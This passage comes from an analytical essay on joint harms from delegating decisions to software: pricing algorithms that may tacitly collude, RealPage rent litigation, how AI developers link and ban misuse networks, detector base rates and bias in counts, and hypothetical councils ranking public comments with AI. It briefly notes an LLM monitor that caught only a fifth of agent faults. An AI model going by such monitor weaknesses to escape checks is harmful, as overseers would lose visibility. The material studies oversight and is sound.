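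The stations' behaviour changed in a way that fits this account. Where both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

Suppose two competing stations use pricing software, and one cuts its price by two cents. It sells a lot of extra petrol if the other takes half a day to notice, but if the other matches the cut within minutes, the first sells about as much as before and earns two cents less on every litre. Once both programs have learned this from experience, neither station has a reason to cut its price. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without communicating because each expects the other to retaliate. Germany's reporting rule may have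 made tacit collusion easier, since software can read the same public prices that help motorists shop around.

### Did the stations really adopt the software?

The most basic objection is that nobody has confirmed who adopted the software. In December 2017, a German trade magazine wrote that software from the Danish firm a2i Systems had been available to station operators since the summer. The firm later told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, but Harrington (2024), an economist who writes on collusion, states that its software was widely adopted there. The study doesn't depend on which firm supplied the stations, but this disagreement shows how little outsiders know about the industry. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of pricing software, which would settle the matter.

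A second possibility is that the markers detected a change of strategy by people. A chain that told its managers to match every price cut would change prices more often and respond faster, so it could be mistaken for an adopter. Such a policy can also raise prices. In 2015 Shell promised its loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations, and two earlier studies cited in the draft found that average petrol prices rose soon afterwards. Assad and colleagues reply that their results hold when they leave out Shell stations and their direct competitors. The final version's markers for crude oil and weather also weaken the objection, because a manager who only watches competitors has no reason to react to either. But a station can qualify on the other two markers alone, so they don't rule it out completely.

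The study's use of postcodes to define markets is also rough. About 94% of stations have a competitor within five kilometres, so more than half of the supposed local monopolies must have one just across a postcode boundary. This error probably made the difference between monopolies and other markets look smaller than it was, because if some of the supposed monopolies were competing with other adopters, their margins should have risen too.

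In 2025 comments to Canada's Competition Bureau, ICLE, a research centre sceptical of new rules on pricing software, argued that algorithms amplify a market's existing characteristics. On this view, markets with few sellers were already prone to tacit collusion. That is plausible, and tacit collusion is certainly easier between two stations selling the same product. Having few sellers may have been necessary for margins to rise, but it wasn't enough, because margins didn't rise in two-station markets where only one station or neither adopted the software.

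### Did the software learn to avoid competition?

The evidence that the programs learned to collude is weaker than the evidence that margins rose. Much of it comes from simulations in which two simple programs set prices against each other and settle on high ones after about a million rounds. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that this would take dozens of years at the German stations' pace of roughly one price change an hour. Frick tested a more modern type of program, which reached high prices in about 50,000 rounds, or six years. But only 36% of simulations produced programs that had learned to punish undercutting enough to make it unprofitable.

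Six years is still much longer than the one-year delay in the draft. But commercial software has a head start because, according to Clark and Ershov, it trains on past prices and sales before it sets any prices. Owners could also have adjusted the settings as they gained experience, though one vendor says 80–90% of them keep the defaults.

The draft describes the workings of only one product in detail, a2i's. It seems closer to a program that predicts from past data than to one that experiments with prices, and theory suggests that a program that only chooses the best price for the moment can't learn to collude. But theoretical work cited in the draft shows that pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion, by changing how firms respond to each other. Motorists pay the same extra amount under either explanation, so whether the algorithms colluded matters more to a court deciding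 who is at fault than to someone asking whether the delegation had a joint effect.

People's reluctance to use pricing software may limit the harm. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found only limited evidence that algorithms encouraged collusion in an experiment where participants could choose whether to delegate their pricing. It argues that earlier work may overstate the risk because many people distrust algorithms and don't adopt them. This is consistent with the German results, where one station that didn't adopt the software was enough to prevent the increase.

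Few other studies have looked at real markets. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) found signs that firms in electricity markets bid as if they also cared about each other's profits when they used the same provider's algorithm. It describes only two earlier empirical studies as closely comparable, the petrol study and one on rents in the United States, where similar software has led to years of litigation.

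### RealPage and the law

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to ICLE's summary of the rent study, Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords using such software priced as if they were maximising their joint profits, which raised rents by an average of about $25 a month per apartment. The same landlords had cut rents faster than others during the recession after 2008, and filled more of their apartments as a result.

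It is not unusual for a landlord to pay for advice on rents, but the lawsuits concerned the effect of many competitors taking advice from the same source. *Tackling Algorithmic Collusion Without Reinventing the Wheel* (Brunton, 2026) describes the US Justice Department's allegation that RealPage's system drew on large pools of sensitive data from competing landlords and shaped their pricing. The petrol stations' software, by contrast, could have worked from competitors' public prices.

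Renters brought their own case, alleging a conspiracy to inflate rents. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official website for the settlements, describes a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented apartments covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants also agreed to change their business practices but denied wrongdoing, and the court didn't decide who was right. Strupp's (2026) *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* reports that the court has since approved the settlement.

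Landlords have also settled with public authorities, as Law360 reports in *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* and *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*. Prosecutors and renters were prepared to call it wrongful for a common adviser to let competitors act together, but these settlements don't establish that a court would have agreed.

The petrol stations would be a harder case because cartel law generally requires an agreement, and Clark and Ershov note that a firm's separate decision to adopt pricing software breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions. They also know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software firm or petrol brand in their study. In a 2026 lecture, Clark distinguishes software that carries out a deliberate cartel, software that helps competitors coordinate through a third party, and software that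 learns to collude by itself. Renters accused RealPage of being such a third party. Nobody knows whether the German stations had a common supplier or separate programs that learned the same behaviour.

Lawyers disagree about how to close the gap. In *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, written for the American Antitrust Institute, Fisher (2026) wants courts to revive the idea that an agreement can be tacit. Brunton would rather use the rules against abuse of a dominant position, which don't require an agreement between competitors. ICLE opposes special rules and would instead ask whether a practice would be legal if a person did it by hand. This test is sensible, but it doesn't obviously help RealPage, since a human consultant who collected confidential data from competing landlords and advised each of them on rents would also attract suspicion.

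New York and California passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. New York's law treats landlords as parties to an illegal agreement if they knowingly or recklessly follow rent recommendations from software that combines several landlords' data. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers all industries, but prohibits the use of a shared pricing algorithm only as part of a conspiracy or when someone coerces a business into adopting the recommended price. Two petrol stations whose separate programs learned from posted prices would probably fall outside both laws. According to Inderst and Thomas (2025), in *Algorithms and Antitrust*, Germany and Italy have gone further, with provisions that can address algorithmic collusion even where the ban on cartels doesn't apply.

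An investigator who read the pricing instructions at every German station would probably have found nothing wrong. An owner who wants the software to earn as much as possible gives it the same goal whether or not the station across the road uses it too, but margins rose only where both stations used it. The researchers found the harm by comparing margins in markets where every station had adopted the software with margins in markets where only some or none had.

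## What the cases share and where lawful delegation differs

The petrol study established a joint harm without identifying anyone responsible, whereas misuse investigators could look for an actor who had broken a rule and was hiding something. Their main cases compare with the petrol stations and the invented councils as follows.

| Case | Hidden common actor | Broken rule | Linking evidence | Outside confirmation | Remedy |
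|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search keywords | Operator of automated accounts | No coordinated abuse | Same topic, similar prompts, further evidence not published | None | Ban |
| Cyber Special Operations | Chinese law enforcement | No covert influence campaigns | One user's status reports | Matching posts, earlier press reports | Ban |
| Dark Clark | Russian operators behind a fake persona | No covert influence campaigns | Internal reports | Peruvian and Polish press | Ban |
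| Fish Food | Rybar network | No covert influence campaigns | One batch of tweets on six X accounts | Earlier research on a related outlet | Ban |
| About 70 fake news sites | French advertising agency | No covert influence campaigns | Shared hosting, near-identical articles within three minutes | None named | Ban, identifiers passed to other companies |
| 29 Claude accounts | One person in Bangladesh | No covert influence campaigns | Same program and batch format | Matching videos | Ban, detectors in case of a return |
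| Dating apps | App studio in China | No fraud | Throwaway organisations, employees' accounts | None named | Ban, details passed to Apple, Google and other AI companies |
| Distillation | Chinese AI laboratories | No unauthorised copying, no false identities | Payments, timing, metadata | Similar findings by OpenAI | Bans, better protection of hidden reasoning |
| Petrol stations | None known | None under ordinary cartel law | None needed | Public price records | None yet |
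| Councils | None, or a shared supplier | None | None needed | Councils' decisions, if somebody studied them | Changes in procedure |

The misuse cases are the hardest for outsiders to confirm because the developer holds the records needed to do so, while the petrol study is the easiest because Germany publishes the prices.

### Where the analogy fails

Many accounts resemble each other because the same actor is behind them, but unrelated actors can also produce similar accounts. In its September report, Anthropic describes two Iranian surveillance units that shared no code or staff. Both used Claude to solve the same technical and usability problems with the state's case management system. Anyone who relied on similar prompts alone would have taken the units for one team. That mistake would have been modest because both units served the same state. It would be larger for two planning departments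 that struggle with the same upload page, since they have far less in common.

Investigators rely on a rule to decide what counts as harm. Without Anthropic's rule against coordinated abuse, the accounts that asked for search keywords would have seemed merely unusual. The councils break no such rule, and writing one would change the problem. If the law required officials to read every comment, a council that didn't would be breaking the law regardless of how many others did the same, and an auditor could establish this by visiting that council alone.

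Concealment is also evidence, because few people have an innocent reason to rotate through 29 accounts or to invent a journalist with a doctorate from Bergen. Investigators of lawful delegation have no such clues, but they can ask people directly, which rarely works with fraudsters. A council has little reason to deny using a summarising tool. Its officials might exaggerate how many comments they still read, so survey answers would need some checking against records.

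Harm from delegation can also depend on how many others delegate and whether they use the same model. Suppose 20 councils in a region consult on bus services, and each has a 30% chance of overlooking comments in poor English. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 overlook these comments is 0.3²⁰, or about one in 29 billion. If all 20 use one model that has a 30% chance of this fault, the chance is 30%. On average, six councils overlook the comments in either case. But when the errors are independent, at least one council will almost certainly notice the complaints, and the others can learn from it. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst needs to know how many councils share a model as well as how many delegate.

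Banning accounts would be a poor remedy here. A banned council would lose a useful service and could buy another from a different supplier. In German towns with two petrol stations, margins rose only where both used the software. Taking it away from one might well have lowered them, but neither owner had done anything to deserve losing it.

### Why most flagged accounts would be innocent

Even where hidden networks exist, finding them is harder than a detector's test results suggest. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to networks. The base rate, meaning the share of accounts that belong to networks before any test, is 0.1%. A detector catches 95% of the network accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 950 accounts rightly and 9,990 wrongly, so only 8.7% of its flags are right. In general, if π is the base rate, s the share of network accounts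 caught and q the false-alarm rate,

share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

A 1% false-alarm rate is lower than most detectors achieved in the experiments on spread-out attacks. On a test set with 1,000 network accounts and 1,000 innocent ones, the same detector would flag 950 of the network accounts and ten of the innocent ones, so 99% of its flags would be right. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns that benchmarks contain a far larger share of misuse than real traffic does, so a benchmark F1 score is a poor guide to a detector's performance in use.

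One way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before flagging anyone. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models this by counting the suspicious matches that an innocent person accumulates by chance. As the required number of matches rises above that chance level, false alarms fall very quickly, but the detector also starts to miss real targets, so the share of correct flags may improve slowly or level off. Some detectors also have a limit on how strict they can be. If a model scores accounts from 1 to 10 and gives 1% of innocent accounts a 10, any threshold that flags anyone will flag at least 1% of innocent accounts.

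A second, independent kind of evidence works better. Suppose investigators check the 10,940 flagged accounts for shared payment details, which also catches 95% of network accounts and wrongly implicates 1% of the rest. About 900 network accounts and 100 innocent ones remain, so 90% of the remaining flags are right. The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Customers of one reseller might send similar prompts and also appear to share a bank card, so the second check would repeat the errors of the first.

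At half an hour per account, reviewing all 10,940 flags would take about 5,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for three investigators. A large developer could afford that, which is one reason linking works in practice even though most flags are false. The remaining problem is that investigators would look through the records of 9,990 people who did nothing wrong.

If none of the 2,000 councils belongs to a hidden network, π is zero and every flag is false, however good the detector, so no staffing level would help. The detector would also flag many councils, because they use similar prompts at similar times.

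### Why a count can tolerate errors

Errors affect counting differently. Suppose an analyst draws a random sample of 10,000 conversations and wants to know how many are full handovers, in which the user gives the model a whole task and contributes no judgement. A classifier flags 23% of the sample. In earlier tests, it caught 90% of full handovers and wrongly flagged 5% of other conversations.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest handles the same problem when it measures how often users see forbidden content. Let θ be the true share, p the flagged share, r the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and f its false-alarm rate. The flagged share is a mixture of correct and false flags:

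p = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f) = (0.23 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.21

So about 21% of the conversations are full handovers. If the error rates are known exactly, the only uncertainty comes from the random sample, and the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) / (r − f) = 0.0042 / 0.85 ≈ 0.005

or about half a percentage point.

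Of the 2,300 flags, about 390 are wrong, and the classifier misses about 210 full handovers. If each flag led to a ban, about 390 people would lose their accounts over something they hadn't done. An analyst who only wants a count doesn't need to know which flags are wrong, only roughly how many, because the formula subtracts them from the total.

Flagging errors matter even less when measuring trends. If r and f stay the same from one quarter to the next, subtracting one quarter's flagged share from the other's cancels the constant f term, so the true change is the change in the flagged share divided by r − f. A rise in the flagged share from 23% to 26% would mean a true rise of about 3.5 percentage points.

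### When the correction breaks down

Nobody knows the classifier's error rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that studies using a language model as a classifier usually publish a single figure with no interval, and argues that the interval should include uncertainty about the classifier as well as the sample. Suppose staff estimated the error rates by reading 200 full handovers and 200 other conversations. The standard error of the 21% figure would then rise from 0.5 to about 1.6 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 24%. Running the classifier on a million more conversations would barely narrow that interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the error rates on only 400 conversations.

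*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied the same formula to security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of skills, and the corrected figure was 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The close match is only weak confirmation of the raw figure, because the error rates came from 63 vulnerable and 137 safe skills. That sample size alone gives the corrected figure a standard error of about 2.5 points.

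Using error rates from another setting is riskier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that researchers can apply error rates measured on one model's output to another's only if the classifier behaves the same way on both. A classifier tested on students' essays may have twice the false-alarm rate on planning documents, which are full of instructions and deadlines. If f is really 10%, the true share of full handovers is about 16%, not 21%, and a larger sample wouldn't reveal the mistake. The paper also shows that the correction becomes unstable when r and f are close. If the classifier caught 60% of handovers and wrongly flagged 40% of everything else, the formula would multiply any random error in p by five.

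A low count can also be poor evidence that a problem is rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked AI agents for faults as they handled customers' transactions. The model recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault, and in one setting it reported no faults. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such an insensitive checker is almost no evidence of how common the faults are. A developer that reports finding no sign of harmful delegation should therefore also publish how many known examples its classifier recognises.

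Rare behaviour is hard to count for a different reason, which is that false alarms can hide it. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when only 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. With the 5% false-alarm rate in the handover example, if a rare behaviour doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations, the flagged share would rise from 5.09% to 5.17%, too little to notice in a sample of 10,000. A mediocre classifier can therefore measure lawful delegation reasonably well, because it is common, but would be useless for counting hidden networks, which are probably rare.

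### What 832 banned accounts can show

Even a good classifier gives the wrong count if the sample is skewed, as records of banned accounts are. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on who was behind it, how much the model helped and what damage resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI users who attack computer systems are becoming more numerous and more dangerous.

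The analysis included only accounts that had triggered an automated safeguard or attracted an investigator's attention, and that had left enough detail for the researchers to map their techniques onto a standard catalogue of attacks. It therefore misses attackers who went unnoticed, and may miss those who did little before they were banned. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the accounts are a subset, and that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

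Better detection could explain the whole increase. Suppose that half of all attackers are at medium risk or above throughout the year. In the first half of the year, Anthropic catches low-risk attackers twice as often as the others, perhaps because their clumsy requests set off classifiers. The higher-risk group then makes up 33% of the bans. In the second half, the classifiers improve, and Anthropic catches the higher-risk group about 1.3 times as often as the low-risk one. The higher-risk group's share of bans rises to 56%, even though the mix of attackers is the same.

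There is no evidence that this happened, and Guru and colleagues have some evidence for a real change. In the second half of the year, they saw more requests to find user accounts on a network and to copy data out automatically, which suggest that the attacker is already inside. But these requests passed through the same filter as everything else. The risk scores also draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could affect both which accounts enter the sample and how they score.

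The bias may grow because Anthropic has used the analysis to adjust its classifiers towards the highest-risk attackers. This is sensible for defence, but the next sample will probably contain more of them for that reason alone. Police records have the same weakness. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) cites research showing that software trained on arrest data sends officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most, and adds that unequal surveillance can reduce the accuracy of any classifier that uses such data.

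The 832 accounts are still useful for comparing known attackers with one another. The 54 that used Claude to move from one compromised machine to others had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, so defenders know to look for that behavior first. The data can't show how many of Claude's users are attackers, or whether that number is growing.

Pinterest avoids this problem by keeping measurement separate from enforcement. A random sample would contain few violations, so Dobi and colleagues sample suspicious items more often and weight them less, so that an item ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. The enforcement models' scores affect the chance of selection but never serve as labels, so the estimate stays comparable when Pinterest changes its enforcement rules. The results correlate only weakly with user reports, which suggests that a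 count based on those reports would have produced different results.

A study of delegation needs the same separation. If analysts examined only conversations that a classifier had flagged for excessive reliance on AI, their findings would mostly reflect how the classifier selects conversations.

### Methods that transfer

Some of the investigators' methods, such as clustering without a preset target, work even when there is no culprit. An analyst who has never thought about public consultations won't write a classifier for them, but a tool like Clio might reveal a large group of conversations in which officials ask an AI to rank public comments. It can reveal any common use, harmful or not. However, failing to find a pattern with Clio doesn't prove that the pattern is absent.

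Matching records with outside data can also be used to study lawful delegation, though for a different purpose. OpenAI searched X for tweets its model had written so that it could find out who was posting them. A researcher could search councils' published reports for signs of AI writing to find out how common it is. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) did this for job adverts, press releases and consumer complaints. It estimated the AI-modified share of each collection without deciding who wrote any single document or using a developer's logs.

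Its accuracy tests show that small percentages can be misleading. For a set of United Nations press releases that contained no AI text, the method estimated 2.5% AI text, with a stated margin of only 0.2 points. The estimate for LinkedIn job adverts after ChatGPT's release was about 3%, which would have meant little by itself. The study compares it with a pre-ChatGPT level, which should remove much of any constant error. The method also detects only whether AI wrote the text, so it would miss an official who read nothing but an AI summary and then wrote the report by hand.

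Counting cases still requires human reviewers, who read a random sample to measure the classifier's errors and look again when a result changes suddenly. Misuse investigators, by contrast, read an account's conversations to decide whether to ban it. At Pinterest, an unexpected jump in a count leads to a second round of labelling on the same items, and experts examine the items that contributed most to the jump before anyone accepts it as real.

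Companies could share figures as well as tips. OpenAI notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that operators may use several models. It found, for example, that the user behind "No Bell" had also prepared image prompts for Google's Gemini. Councils switch suppliers too, and a developer can't tell from its own figures where they went. To correct for this, developers would need to agree on what counts as a full handover and publish their totals. They wouldn't need to tell each other which councils were their customers, and lawful customers would have good reason to resent it if they did.

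### One vendor, 500 councils

In a case between the hidden network and the unconnected users, a common actor exists but has done nothing wrong. Suppose one software vendor sells a consultation tool to 500 of the 2,000 councils. In the tool's standing instructions, the vendor tells the model to rank comments by their relevance to planning policy and to put comments without a planning argument last. The councils don't coordinate, and most officials have never seen the instructions.

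Some of the influence operations Anthropic exposed also relied on central instructions. Unlike the people running them, the vendor advertises its product under its own name and may have chosen the instructions in good faith.

Linking is useful here too. Investigators normally try to show that many accounts belong to one actor. If the vendor calls the model through a single account, the developer has the reverse problem of discovering that the account serves 500 public bodies. If each council has its own account, the developer can link them by their identical instructions. The developer can do either without reading residents' comments or identifying officials.

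Once someone has found the instructions, one person can read them in a minute. A single conversation is enough to show that a rule putting comments without a planning argument last will disadvantage residents who don't know what a planning argument is. Linking shows that the same sentence influences what officials read in 500 places.

Researchers could also test the tool without using anybody's data. They could write 200 pairs of comments, each pair making the same point in fluent and then clumsy English, and submit them to invented consultations. A ranking that ignored style would put the clumsy version lower about half the time. If it did so in 130 of the 200 pairs, the result would be more than four standard errors from an even split, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

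The shared tool also affects counting. Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 sampled conversations come from this vendor. If the classifier misreads the vendor's format as a full handover, it will probably repeat the mistake in all 2,500 and inflate the result by as much as 25 percentage points. The standard error of half a point would not reflect this, because it assumes that mistakes are independent. An analyst who groups conversations by template can check the vendor's format once and correct all of them.

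The remedy is also simpler than for unconnected users, because the vendor can change one instruction and give 500 councils a different ranking the next morning. This is also a concern, since the vendor could make the ranking worse just as quickly.

### Is counting lawful use surveillance?

People who break no rules can reasonably object to anyone monitoring them for patterns. They came to the model for help with a letter or a spreadsheet, not to take part in a social study. If they expect the developer to look for signs of dependence, some will avoid asking questions whose answers would have helped them. A company or government might also later use the monitoring records for another purpose.

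The September report gives this objection some support. Anthropic's staff reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company had reasons to look, since some of the work could have military uses and similar users had evaded its regional restrictions, but the review still exposed the work of scientists doing nothing dangerous. Anthropic writes that developers will gain a view of real-world use "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack", and that this could inform policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement, so a civil servant might reasonably wonder who else will want access to it.

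A usage study that produces counts could also be made to produce dossiers on individuals with little technical change. In one of Anthropic's cases, a commercial surveillance firm had Claude sort social media posts by the poster's location, demographic group and political leaning. A usage study also has a model sort text into categories. The firm linked those categories to people, whereas a study that only needs counts should discard the link, and outsiders have to trust that it does.

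Monitoring may also be uneven. A large city with a legal department can negotiate zero data retention, while a small district accepts the standard terms. A study of the remaining logs would mainly cover small districts. If it found that they delegate most, a minister could use the result to embarrass them, although they might delegate because each has only one planning officer.

Some of these objections have good replies. A developer can count from a small sample. If it handles ten million relevant conversations, a sample of 10,000 includes one in every thousand, and the analyst sees only totals. A search for hidden networks has to compare all the accounts, and in the earlier calculation investigators then open the records of 9,990 innocent people. Someone who accepts that search to stop fraud has little reason to reject a count, which is much less intrusive. Without the count, the developer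 would still have the logs, and the public would know less about a change that affects everyone.

On balance, the objection rules out linking lawful users to each other, because doing so is intrusive and would not identify a culprit. It is much weaker against counts with strong privacy protection, as long as the developer publishes its questions in advance and nobody can trace a result to an account. Promises alone are poor protection, since Clio's operators can switch off its safeguards for enforcement.

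Councils are also an easier case than private users because they act on the public's behalf and residents are entitled to ask how they handle comments. A questionnaire to 2,000 councils would not intrude on anyone's conversations and might be more complete than any developer's logs. No such alternative exists for people who ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner, so there is a stronger case for privacy-protected counts of those users and a greater need for the protection.

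Clio's definition of private information covers facts that could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 employees or a village of 100 people. A count that protects this information can't show what a particular small council asked for, so researchers can't compare the council's requests with its decisions. Evidence of harm would have to come mostly from the councils themselves.

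### Evidence for and against harm in the councils

The following evidence would reveal more about residents' influence than a count of delegation or a survey of officials' satisfaction with their summaries.

| Evidence | Would suggest harm | Would count against harm |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | After adopting a model, councils change their plans less often in response to comments than councils that still read them | Plans change as often as before, or more often |
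| Neighbouring councils | The fall is larger where councils share a model | Sharing a model makes no difference |
| Rankings | Clumsy comments rank below fluent ones that make the same point | Both versions rank equally |
| Officials' knowledge | Officials can't name objections that appear only in low-ranked comments | They know these objections at least as well as officials who read by hand |
| Original comments | Software records show that officials rarely open them | Officials open them regularly, including low-ranked ones |
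| Loss of the tool | Staff struggle to run a consultation without it | Staff manage, but more slowly |

The comparison of neighbouring councils most resembles the petrol study. If plans became less responsive regardless of which model a council's neighbours used, the councils might have 2,000 separate problems that each could fix alone. A larger effect among neighbouring councils that share a model would indicate a joint harm.

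No single row is conclusive. Officials may ignore the original comments because the summaries are excellent, and a fall in the number of changed plans could mean that councils are proposing better plans. The fair comparison is with how officials actually read comments before they had the tool, not with an ideal official who read all 900.

Adoption isn't random either. Councils that are short of money probably adopt the tool first, and they may also have less freedom to change a plan. The petrol study needed an instrumental variable to deal with this problem. Councils could instead run an experiment, for example by randomly assigning each of 800 consultations to one of two groups. Officials would work from the ranked summary alone in one group and would also read every comment in the other.

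If officials changed the plan in 12% of the first group and 20% of the second, the difference would be about three standard errors, which would be strong evidence that the unread comments mattered. If the rates were nearly equal, and officials in both groups responded to the same kinds of objection, there would be much less reason to worry about lost influence. A trial of a few months couldn't detect a slow loss of skill, so researchers would need to repeat it with officials who had relied on summaries for years.
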